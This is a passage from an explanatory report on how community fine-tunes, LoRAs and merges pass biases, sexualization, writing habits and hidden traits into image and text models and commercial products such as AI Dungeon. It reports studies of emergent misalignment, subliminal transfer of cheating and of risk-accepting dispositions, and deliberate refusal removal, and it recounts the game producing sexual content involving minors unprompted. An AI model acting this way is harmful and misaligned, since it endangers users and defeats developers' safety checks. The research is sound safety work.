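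### Stacked LoRAs and repeated merges

Users often load several LoRAs at once, perhaps one for a painting style, one for skin detail and one for lighting. The program adds all of them to the base model:

W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂ + s₃B₃A₃

The user chooses the strengths s₁, s₂ and s₃. Each LoRA adds whatever was common in its training pictures, so each of three LoRAs chosen for technical improvements may also change how people look in the generated images.

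Adding LoRAs to a model could narrow the variety of its output, as a simplified example shows, though real networks don't respond this neatly. Suppose a base model draws women aged 20 to 70, and a LoRA trained on pictures of 24-year-olds moves every age halfway toward 24. The range becomes 22 to 47. A second LoRA like the first makes it 23 to 35.5, a quarter of the original spread. If the second LoRA were instead trained on pictures of 60-year-olds, the range would be 41 to 53.5, which is equally narrow but centered on an older age. In this example, any LoRA trained on uniform pictures reduces variety, and LoRAs trained on similar pictures all move ages toward the same point.

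Merging could also narrow variety between models. An average keeps the changes that all its models share and shrinks the rest. If n models each have a unique change, equally large and in unrelated directions, the average of those changes is 1/√n the size of one. Merging four models leaves half, and merging four such merges, made from sixteen different models, leaves a quarter. If the shared change favors young women with smooth skin, the merges will increasingly produce that face and lose what distinguished their source models. The experiments on shared and unshared traits in language models are consistent with this, but they didn't measure variety in pictures.

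### What people make and share on Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic's main study, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, measures what Civitai's users produce. They used the site's public interface to collect data on 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models published between late November 2022 and December 2024. Civitai gives each image one of five ratings, from PG to XXX, loosely based on American film ratings. The share of not-safe-for-work images rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent at the end of December 2024.

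A program that estimates age and gender detected 29,073 people in a sample of 40,636 images spread over the whole period.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated age | 23.7 | 31.2 |
| Standard deviation of age, in years | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Share of images rated above PG | 85.4% | 73.7% |

There were 6.24 women for every man. Of the models with the promotional tag "woman", 21 percent were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3 percent of those tagged "man". Even a collection of hairstyles with more than 180,000 downloads was tagged "sexy". Its creator may have chosen the tag to attract attention, so the tag alone doesn't show that the hairstyles come with a sexualized body.

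Some of these figures probably overstate the difference between women and men. Wagner and Cetinic point out that automatic filters wrongly flag pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, and Civitai relies partly on such filters. The comparison also counts every image rated above PG, including images that a film board would let teenagers see.

A larger problem is using the 80 percent figure to measure the models, because it describes what users chose to make and post. A user can ask a fairly neutral model for pornography, or generate fifty ordinary portraits and one nude and post only the nude. The share can also rise because different people join the site or because explicit pictures get more attention there. The figure doesn't show how likely a model from Civitai is to produce a nude image of a customer who asks for a business portrait.

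The figures do show what many people on the site want, which helps explain why some models become popular. A checkpoint that reliably produces images of attractive young women will do well with this audience, and a company that picks its model by download count is partly adopting the audience's taste. About 15 percent of the LoRAs and similar add-ons imitated real people, which raises separate problems of consent and moderation.

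### Sexualization without a community model

A sexualized picture is weak evidence that a product contains a community component, because official models produce such pictures too. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, scored Stable Diffusion's pictures with an automatic classifier. The average score for "sexy" was 0.04 for prompts about a man, 0.06 for a person and 0.26 for a woman. Stable Diffusion's safety filter blacked out some of the results for "woman".

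Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, found sexualized results in two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. They used the developers' released versions of both, without any community layer. F-Lite's developer had trained it only on images labeled safe for work.

Dinkar and colleagues made 5,984 pictures from prompts about men, women and non-binary people with various physical traits, such as "a man with grey hair". They gave each prompt to both image models twice, once as written and once after a language model had expanded it. Sixty women and non-binary people in Britain, all regular social media users, then rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three raters for each.

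Twenty-two percent of the ratings fell in the upper half of a six-point scale from safe to not safe for work. Raters placed 86.5 percent of the pictures among the three lightest of six skin tones and 74 percent in the 18 to 34 age range. They agreed moderately about sexualization and more closely about age and skin tone. The results did not differ significantly between the two image models or between the two ways of writing the prompt.

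Contrary to what the older findings would suggest, women described in neutral terms received lower ratings for sexual content than women described with unflattering traits or men described with flattering ones. Unflattering traits, such as frizzy hair, tended to make pictures more sexualized. The 22 percent figure is therefore an average across prompts with very different results, not the rate for plain requests such as "a woman".

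The study provides a baseline for tracing a behavior to its source. If an app built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 returns sexualized pictures to one customer in five, the base model alone could account for all of them.

### The Lensa avatars

The portrait app Lensa is the best-known case of a product that sexualized its customers, and many people have since suspected that similar apps use hobbyist models. In November 2022 its maker, Prisma Labs, launched "Magic Avatars", a paid feature that used Stable Diffusion to turn a customer's photographs into stylized portraits. A reporter for MIT Technology Review ordered 100 portraits. Sixteen showed her topless, and another 14 showed her in extremely skimpy clothes and overtly sexualized poses, while her colleagues had been portrayed as astronauts and warriors. She is Asian, and many of her avatars seemed to her to be modeled on anime or video game characters.

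This was one person's trial, but others had similar results. *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society* (Miltner, 2024), an analysis of 135 articles about Lensa, describes a test in which *The Guardian* gave the app photographs of well-known women. The app's image of the aviator Amelia Earhart showed her naked, leaning on what appeared to be a bed.

The reporter attributed her results to Stable Diffusion and to LAION-5B, the billions of internet images used to train it. Miltner found that the press as a whole blamed these two almost exclusively. Prisma also pointed to unfiltered online data and said that all genders faced "sporadic sexualization".

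Stable Diffusion probably contributed to Lensa's sexualized avatars of women. Prisma confirmed that Lensa used the model, and Ghosh and Caliskan later showed that the model sexualizes women on its own. The app's prompts probably contributed too, since the reporter's avatars were clothed when she told Lensa she was male. Separating the two causes would require running Prisma's prompts and the same photographs through plain Stable Diffusion.

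Neither the reporter's account nor Miltner's summary of press explanations mentions a community fine-tune, LoRA or merge. That doesn't quite rule one out, because hobbyists had already published fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion by then, including animation models, and one of these could explain the anime look of some avatars. But the base model's training data or a prompt asking for anime could explain it equally well. On the available evidence, Lensa's results came from a base model's defaults and the company's own prompts.

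### Base models compared with their community derivatives

Comparing a base model with its derivatives on the same neutral prompts is the most direct way to see what hobbyists added. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) came close to this on a large scale in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, though only with objects. They prompted 103 models from Hugging Face for 100 everyday objects and generated three images for each.

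They measured three things. The first is how evenly the unrequested objects are distributed, B_D, where a low value means that the same few things keep turning up. The second is the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture, H_J. If a prompt asks for an apple and the picture adds a tree, H_J rises. The third is how often a classifier fails to recognize the requested object, M_G. The overall score combines them:

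Bias = −[ln B_D + ln(1 − H_J) + ln(1 − M_G)]

A higher score, meaning one closer to zero or above it, indicates more bias.

| Type of model | B_D | H_J | M_G | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 10.8 | 0.52 | 0.2% | −1.60 |
| Photorealistic | 11.1 | 0.54 | 0.04% | −1.59 |
| Art | 10.0 | 0.62 | 5.4% | −1.16 |
| Anime | 10.4 | 0.60 | 8.3% | −1.15 |

Models tuned for art or anime were clearly more biased, mostly because they added things or left out what was requested. Vice and colleagues noticed that many of them drew particular characters or a particular style regardless of the prompt. For the most extreme anime model, the classifier failed to find the requested object in 79 percent of the pictures. The evenness score differed much less between the groups, so these results give little support to the idea that fine-tuning always makes a model repeat the same few objects.

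The groups also don't separate official models from community ones. Vice and colleagues count Stability AI's SDXL as photorealistic and a version of Juggernaut, a popular community model, as general-purpose. The Juggernaut version scored −2.10 and SDXL −1.45, so a community model can be less biased about objects than an official one.

In *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2025) compared pictures of people generated by the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face and the five most downloaded on Civitai. According to their preprint, *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024), the Hugging Face models were all official releases, and the Civitai models were community models such as Realistic Vision and DreamShaper. They generated 24,000 pictures from 50 prompts in nine categories, including nudity, sexual acts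 and several kinds of violence.

An automatic moderation service graded the pictures. The average harm score was 0.103 for the official models and 0.225 for the community models. These scores can't be the proportion of unsafe pictures, because on average only 35.5 percent of a model's pictures were safe, according to the paper. But the difference between the groups is large and statistically clear. The community model epiCRealism was the least safe, with 18 percent of its pictures judged safe, and Stable Diffusion 3 was the safest, with 55 percent.

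The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence of inheritance. Stable Diffusion 3 improves the official group's average, but it was the newest of the ten models, so none of the others can descend from it. The prompts also asked for harmful pictures, and a model that readily draws nudity on request may not do so when asked for something ordinary, such as a passport photo.

The models in the study sometimes defaulted to female anatomy. When Schneider and Hagendorff asked for nude men, about 12 percent of the pictures gave them female genitals, whereas nude women always had female genitals. They conclude that the models were trained on far more female than male nudity, and they consider this especially true of epiCRealism and DreamShaper.

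Only Wagner and Cetinic tested both community checkpoints and base models with neutral prompts about people. They prompted the ten most downloaded checkpoints on Civitai with the single words "woman" and "man", using the same settings and random seed. They compared the results with those from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the base models of most of the ten. In the checkpoints' images, the women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The two base models also depicted women and men differently, but less markedly.

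This finding comes closest to what a company would want to know before building a portrait app on one of these checkpoints, and it suggests that community training strengthened a bias already in the base models. But Wagner and Cetinic compare the images only visually and report no rates. With one seed, a single unrepresentative picture can make a model look much worse than it is. The checkpoints were also the most popular ones on a site where most of the pictures are sexual, so less popular derivatives may behave differently.

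## Writing habits, personas and missing refusals in shared text models

A fine-tuned text model, like an image LoRA, learns whatever its training examples have in common. Many of those examples are stories and conversations that another language model wrote, so the fine-tune can pick up that model's habits. This can happen even when the other model is not the fine-tune's base or part of any merge, and the base-model field on the fine-tune's page does not list it.

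### Role-play logs

*PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes an early dataset of this kind. It consists of chats from Character.AI, a site where users talk to characters played by a language model. From December 2022, volunteers used a script to copy their chats and send them to PygmalionAI, a hobbyist group that wanted to train its Pygmalion role-play models on them. The public release contains 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters, totaling about a million messages.

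Each record includes the character's greeting and usually a description of the character, sometimes with sample dialogue. A model fine-tuned on these records typically learns to predict the character's replies from the description and the conversation so far. Character.AI's model wrote those replies, so the fine-tuned model learns to imitate a commercial chatbot. Gosling and Dale found that the characters' messages were generally longer than the users', and they suspected that Character.AI had trained its own model on role-play text.

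The logs also reflect the tastes of their contributors. Anime, fantasy and action were the most common categories, which Gosling and Dale attribute partly to the many anime fans in their community. A few users contributed far more text than the rest. The median conversation has 10 turns, but the longest has 11,491, about 1.1 percent of all the messages. If a trainer uses every message, that one conversation supplies as many as 1,149 conversations of median length.

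Gosling and Dale did not check every log, and they warn that some may contain unsuitable material. They also did not test what models learn from the logs. A model trained on them would probably stay in character, write long replies and often use anime and fantasy plots. It might also refuse less often if the characters in the logs rarely broke off a scene, but the paper doesn't report how often they did.

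### Stock phrases from larger models

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) measured which words and phrases language models overuse. They had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared the frequency of each word or phrase with its frequency in human writing. In the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common as in human text, partly because human writers hardly ever use it. The phrase "heart hammered ribs", counted with small words left out, was 1,192 times as common.

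A phrase like this can pass from one model to another through ordinary training. Researchers call the model that writes the training text the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. At each point in a text, the student gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Training reduces

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is how often token w comes next in the teacher's text, and q(w) is the probability the student gives it. The sum is smallest when q equals p. Suppose the teacher names its heroine Elara in 20 of 100 stories. A student that learned those stories perfectly would give the name a 20 percent chance at the same point, even if its base model had given it 1 percent.

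Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how much style depends on the training text. They trained a classifier to guess which of two models, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B, had written a passage, and it was right 96.5 percent of the time. After they fine-tuned both models on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell to 59.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on text by Llama and another on text by Gemma, and the classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9 percent of the time.

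These habits extend beyond single phrases. When another language model paraphrased the answers of four open models, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the source 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that models trained on another model's outputs also reproduce its typical sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Deleting every "Elara" from a dataset would therefore probably remove the name but leave much of the style.

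A stock phrase in a product is poor evidence of where the product came from. Paech and colleagues compared 67 models and found that 98.5 percent of them had "flickered" among their 120 most overused words. About two thirds heavily overused some version of "voice barely above a whisper". A model's whole list of overused phrases is more informative, because the lists were more alike within a model family than between families. But even a strong overall resemblance can mislead. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without any text from xAI's Grok and then gave it Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8 percent of them to ChatGPT.

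### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student that learns to write "Elara" has seen the name in its training text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a trait from text that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
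2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but doesn't get the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

Feng and colleagues ran this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and 25,800 lists. A student trained with a rank-1 LoRA answered "cat" 87 percent of the time, compared with only 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. For high-rank LoRAs, training 40 times on the same 10,000 lists worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

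Nief, Fu and colleagues had found the strongest effect at middle ranks and none with full fine-tuning (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the lowest ranks passed on the preference best. Their 87 percent figure comes from the learning rate that gave the strongest effect, so it is close to a best case. However, hobbyists often use low-rank LoRAs, so the favorable conditions aren't unusual.

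Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They recorded the model's internal numbers, h, with the cat instruction and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference over many prompts:

v = average of [h(cat instruction) − h(neutral instruction)]

Adding v to the internal numbers of a model that hasn't been given the instruction makes it answer "cat" more often and slightly changes which numbers it writes in its lists. A student model trained to reproduce those lists develops a shift close to v, and with it a preference for cats. Traits for which adding v had no effect, such as a preference for raccoons or frogs, did not pass to the student. Training a different base model on the same lists doesn't make it prefer cats, because it represents cats by a different pattern of internal numbers.

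Feng and colleagues found only weak subliminal learning between different base models, which limits how often it could matter in community models. A hobbyist who trains Llama on ChatGPT's answers therefore faces little risk from it. The risk is greater when somebody trains a Llama model on text generated by another fine-tune of the same Llama base.

The effect also depends on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model trained on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves named the wolf 50.4 percent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The untrained model named it 8.9 percent of the time. A company that writes its own system prompt might suppress such a trait without knowing it was there.

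Most experiments concern simple preferences, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on more complex behavior in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. Another student, trained on the lists of a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Both students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than plain text. Ordinary answers were enough in a third experiment. A student trained on general answers from a teacher skilled at counting letters improved its own letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 percent.

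A test for one trait can miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when a student model learns from a teacher model with a favorite animal, city or color, the student's preference for similar ones often rises too, sometimes by more than its preference for the favorite itself.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that a disposition can also pass between different base models through correct answers to ordinary questions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people for the sake of a business goal, and another to avoid those risks. Both copies answered the same science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They then trained student models on one copy's answers or the other's, and tested them on scenarios in which a business goal conflicted with human safety. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B avoided the harmful choice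 51.5 percent of the time when trained on the cautious copy's answers and 28.1 percent when trained on the other copy's.

Much of the effect came from about 2 percent of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have chosen differently. These were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points. With teachers built on a Mistral model, however, the Granite students hardly differed. Still, checking a dataset for wrong or offensive answers would not have caught this problem.

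### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for their interesting results, but only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

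Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested for it in 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the influence of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became misaligned in each of two training runs. When misalignment appeared, the models had already learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. A hobbyist who keeps training long after a model has learned its task may therefore be taking an unnecessary risk.

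Smaller models are more vulnerable to other kinds of training data than to insecure code. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on bad advice could produce misalignment even through a rank-1 LoRA. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time after training on harmful medical data, but never after training on insecure code.

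Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They tested for eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behavior before training and r′ the rate afterward, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

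A model that goes from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.5, because 60 percent is halfway between its starting rate and the worst possible rate, 100 percent. The table gives averages over all the datasets.

| Model | Shift toward misaligned behavior, Δ | Change in refusal rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | −2.8 |
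| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.0 |

Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers barely shifted, so the bad answers caused most of the change. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its score may reflect poorer answers rather than misalignment. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may not show robust alignment, because its unusual design means a LoRA can't modify a large part of the network.

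Size made no clear difference here, contrary to Schreiber and Goldstein's finding. The two studies used different training data and tests, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. They also found that the eight questions from the original experiment can miss real changes. After training on insecure code, the eight models scored an average of zero on those questions, but their discrimination rose by an average of 0.18 on the Δ scale.

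A community dataset might cause emergent misalignment even if it contains no bad advice. Domingues and colleagues cite studies that produced it by training on individually harmless examples, such as scatological answers or statements of aesthetic preference. None of the experiments described here used role-play logs, so they don't show whether chats with cruel or manipulative characters would have the same effect. Zhou and Rodolà found that whether a misaligned fine-tune's misalignment survives a merge depends largely on the model it is merged with.

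### Loss of refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it. Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2023 onward in which small amounts of training data, harmful or harmless, made models more likely to answer dangerous requests, including when fine-tuned with LoRA. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by 6.51 percent in models of the standard design. A likely reason is that ordinary training examples contain few refusals, so training doesn't penalize the model for refusing less often as its weights change for other purposes.

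Refusing dangerous requests and behaving well in general are partly separate. In the table above, refusal rates changed by at most 6.3 points, and in all three Gemma models they rose slightly even as misaligned behavior increased. Similarly, training cut the share of business scenarios in which Tang and Yen's risk-accepting teacher avoided harm from 50.6 to 24.9 percent, but its compliance with requests on a standard test of harmful prompts rose only from 4.5 to 5.5 percent. A company that checks only whether a model refuses such prompts could miss a large change in how the model makes decisions.

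The makers of uncensored models remove refusals on purpose, often so that a story or role-play doesn't stop when it turns violent or sexual. A company that adopts such a model for storytelling may find that it also gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks. Some refusals can also remain, as AI Dungeon's account of Hermes 3 suggests.

A model may also lack refusals because it never learned them. Hammoud and colleagues reported low safety scores for OpenBioLLM and a popular community merge, but those scores don't show that fine-tuning removed any refusals. A specialist model built on a base model without chat training would have had few refusals to remove. Testing whether fine-tuning removed them would require giving the same prompts to the model it started from.

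### Which routes have the strongest evidence

These routes differ in how well experiments support them, and most of the experiments used models that researchers trained for the purpose. From strongest to weakest:

1. **Writing habits from a larger model's text.** Sun and colleagues made different models sound alike by changing their training text, and made copies of one model sound different. Those were laboratory fine-tunes. Paech and colleagues measured stock phrases in published models but did not trace where each model got them.
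2. **Loss of refusals.** Several laboratory studies found it after ordinary fine-tuning. Hammoud and colleagues also measured weak refusals in published fine-tunes and a real community merge, although without the before-and-after comparison that would establish the cause.
3. **Emergent misalignment.** Controlled experiments show large effects in some models and almost none in others. Anyone can download some of the misaligned LoRAs, but researchers made them to study the problem.
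4. **Traits passed through unrelated text.** Several groups have reproduced subliminal learning, but it works best with a shared base model and a matching prompt. Tang and Yen's result needs neither a shared base nor strange data, but it varied between model pairs. Both are laboratory findings.
5. **Personas and plots from role-play logs.** PIPPA is a real community dataset, which hobbyists collected to train real community models. What those models learned from it remains an inference from the contents of the logs.

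## How hobbyist models enter commercial products

A company can sell access to a hobbyist's model without training anything itself. It can offer the model to customers by name, charge other companies to use it in their programs, or run it inside its own product.

Two image services, Sogni and Getimg, are examples of the first route. Sogni's *Juggernaut XL* describes three versions of Juggernaut XL, a community checkpoint built on SDXL. Subscribers pay a flat monthly price to use them and more than 100 other models. Getimg's *Generate images with Dreamshaper* advertises the community model DreamShaper, one of more than 80 models on the site. A customer who picks DreamShaper by name can look up where it came from. But Sogni also lets developers call Juggernaut XL from their own programs, whose users may never see the model's name.

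OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent language models by the token, takes the second route. OpenRouter's *Llama 3 8B Lunaris* (2024) lists Lunaris, a merge by the hobbyist Sao10K, at 4 cents per million input tokens and 5 cents per million output tokens. Different companies can host the same model, and OpenRouter chooses between them by price or speed, so a developer who requests Lunaris may not know which company ran the model.

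In May 2024 OpenRouter also offered Psyfighter v2, at $1 per million tokens. Its makers had merged the story model Tiefighter with two other models, hoping to add medical knowledge to its fiction. They warned against using the merged model for medical advice or therapy because it was very likely to mix in fictional material. They expected storytelling habits from one component model to carry over into the medical subject matter of another. A developer choosing a model from a price list could easily miss that warning.

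Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, takes the third route by offering Lunaris inside its game under the name Fable. AI Dungeon is the best-documented case of hobbyist models in a commercial product, partly because its own training data became public at the start.

### The first training file, 2019 to 2021

Nick Walton created the game at a Brigham Young University laboratory, as Game Developer reported. He fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on text_adventures.txt, a file of about 30 megabytes that he had scraped from ChooseYourStory, a site for interactive fiction. He picked stories written in the second person because the game addresses its player as "you". He preferred the model trained on about two passes through the file.

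Latitude launched the game in December 2019, and it attracted 100,000 players that month, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Some players soon complained that it raised sexual themes unprompted, for example when they tried to travel by mounting a dragon. Walton acknowledged the problem within days. In the game's early months, players also reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

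In July 2020, Latitude added OpenAI's much more capable GPT-3 to its game. OpenAI required most of its customers to use its content filters, but not Latitude. In April 2021, OpenAI found that some players were typing words that caused the game to generate sexual stories about children, and it told Latitude to act.

Latitude, which makes AI Dungeon, says OpenAI was its only supplier of language models at the time. It could either build a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked ordinary fantasy violence, and it chose to build one. Players found that a phrase such as "8-year-old laptop" could set off the filter, and the first version banned people automatically. Latitude also had staff read players' stories until August 2021.

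Players could therefore lose their accounts unfairly because the filter wrongly flagged harmless text, or because it correctly flagged a passage they hadn't asked the model to write. Only the second case involves inherited behavior.

WIRED also reported a player's analysis of 188,000 adventures from four days in April 2021, which found that 31 percent contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. Like the share of explicit images on Civitai, this figure mixes what people asked for with what the model produced by itself. Some players did manipulate the game, as the AI Incident Database's title for the episode says, but Latitude later acknowledged that many of the affected players weren't at fault.

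### What players found in the file

In May 2021 a player, Aurora, published an analysis of text_adventures.txt in *AuroraPurgatio* to try to show where the unrequested material came from. Walton had confirmed on Twitter on December 7, 2019 that the game was trained on this file, and had deleted it from Latitude's public code repository the next day. The repository kept its history, so Aurora could recover the file.

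The dataset contained 93 stories that Latitude had picked by hand. Aurora searched them for keywords and found sexual assault, graphic violence and racist material, some of it involving minors. The stories were fiction by amateur writers. Aurora objected to Latitude training its models on such material and then punishing customers when similar text appeared, not to the stories' existence.

To check whether the 2021 game still depended on the file, Aurora typed in names from it, including Count Grey, Doctor Kovas, Doctor Kessel and the svelk, a race of dark elves. The game tended to give these characters the roles they had in the original stories. The roles are better evidence than the names, which Aurora had supplied. The characters also appeared unprompted so often that they had become a running joke among players.

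Aurora did not count how often the roles matched or test the names on GPT-3 without Latitude's fine-tuning. GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the web, which could have included some of these stories. Even so, the appearance of such unusual names, unprompted and in the same roles as in the file, is strong evidence that the file still shaped the game's output in 2021.

Aurora went further and called Latitude's fine-tuning the primary source of the content the company was trying to stop. The evidence for this is weaker, because a sexual scene between unnamed characters can't be traced to the file the way a recurring villain can be traced by name. Unsafe output also continued after Latitude's retraining, and the company attributed this partly to OpenAI's own model. Latitude gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped.

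### Spring Dragon

Some players missed the old game, and a hobbyist called Henk717 tried to recreate Dragon, AI Dungeon's large GPT-3 model from 2020. He trained a much smaller Llama model on the version of text_adventures.txt released with the game's first public code, and called the result Spring Dragon. If the recreation had worked, users could expect to see Count Grey, Dr. Kovas and the svelks again.

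Henk717 described Spring Dragon as deliberately flawed, meant only for people nostalgic for 2020, and recommended against using it in merges. But it went into a merge called Slerpeno. In *Slerpeno*, Brouz describes the merge in one line, stating only that it uses the same models as another merge, Stheno, combined by SLERP, so readers would not learn from that line that Spring Dragon was included.

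Slerpeno then went, directly or through other merges, into Xwin-MLewd, published by a hobbyist called Undi95. KoboldAI, a community that builds free tools and models for AI storytelling, made Xwin-MLewd the main ingredient of Tiefighter. In February 2024 Latitude added Tiefighter to AI Dungeon. The full path is:

1. text_adventures.txt, Latitude's training file from 2019
2. Spring Dragon, trained on that file
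3. Slerpeno, a merge that includes Spring Dragon
4. Xwin-MLewd, a merge that includes Slerpeno
5. Tiefighter, built on Xwin-MLewd
6. AI Dungeon, which offered Tiefighter to all its players

So a model trained on the file that had embarrassed Latitude in 2021 was an ancestor of a model the company offered three years later. Nothing suggests that Latitude noticed, but somebody at KoboldAI presumably did, because KoboldAI's page for a Tiefighter variant, *LLaMA2-13B-TiefighterLR*, lists Henk717 as a contributor.

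### Tiefighter's recipe

KoboldAI's *LLaMA2-13B-Tiefighter* gives an unusually full account of how its makers built the model:

1. They started with Xwin-MLewd.
2. They added a LoRA called RetroRodeo, trained on choose-your-own-adventure stories that KoboldAI had used for an earlier model, Skein.
3. They merged the result "at 5%" to weaken the bias toward adventure games that the LoRA had introduced.
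4. They added a second LoRA, Storywriter, and did the same thing at 10 percent.

KoboldAI doesn't spell out the arithmetic. The most natural reading is that 5 percent is the share of the adventure-tuned model in an average with the model it came from. With θ_X for Xwin-MLewd and B₁A₁ for the change made by the RetroRodeo LoRA, the third step gives

0.95θ_X + 0.05(θ_X + B₁A₁) = θ_X + 0.05B₁A₁

A twentieth of the LoRA's change remains. The fourth step adds a tenth of the Storywriter LoRA's change, 0.10B₂A₂, and changes nothing else.

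But some of the adventure bias remained. KoboldAI reports that when users give Tiefighter instructions, "in some cases the adventure data can leak". It suggests putting > before a command, as in a text adventure, but warns that this may push the model further toward fiction. The TiefighterLR variant has a 3 percent share of RetroRodeo, down from 5 percent. According to the hosting service Featherless, its developers wanted the model to be less prone to telling second-person adventures and better at following instructions.

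This is a rare case in which a merge's makers named an unwanted habit, suspected a particular ingredient and reduced its share. But they published no rates for either version, so it isn't clear how often the leak occurred or whether the lower share helped. RetroRodeo may not be the only cause, since Spring Dragon had also learned from adventure stories and was already inside Xwin-MLewd. Turning everything into a second-person adventure is a nuisance in an assistant, but the habit may have been welcome in AI Dungeon because it suits a text adventure.

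### Gaps in the ingredient list

KoboldAI lists Tiefighter's ancestry in 29 lines, some of them repeats. The list includes WizardLM-1.0-Uncensored, whose name indicates that it lacks refusals, and a model from PygmalionAI, the group that collected the Character.AI chats in PIPPA. It also includes a role-play chat adapter with "NSFW" in its name.

Some entries in KoboldAI's list of ingredients are partly guesswork. KoboldAI marks one ingredient, SuperCOT, as an "undisclosed version" and two others as "version assumed". For a merge called Huginn, it can only quote a remark that the merge contains "a lot of different models", with five examples. KoboldAI tried to make the list complete, but says it may not have credited every LoRA or model involved.

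A component model's name is a poor guide to what the finished model does. KoboldAI states that Xwin-MLewd, despite its name, has no strong bias toward sexual content. The claim is plausible, but it comes from people who had chosen the model, is not backed by published measurements, and does not rule out a mild bias. A company with young players would want to run its own test before relying on it.

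The main component of another ingredient, Legerdemain, was Holodeck, a model trained only on stories. CalderaAI, which made Legerdemain, wrote that it also seemed to inherit Holodeck's detailed descriptions, wordiness and characters with personality. These traits were wanted, and this too was an impression rather than a measurement.

### MythoMax becomes the default

Tiefighter was the second hobbyist merge that Latitude adopted. Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates* dates the experimental release of the first, MythoMax, to December 19, 2023. MythoMax became an official model on January 16, 2024, after fixes that cut empty replies by a factor of more than 50. Tiefighter followed on February 20 as an experimental model, free and unlimited for every player.

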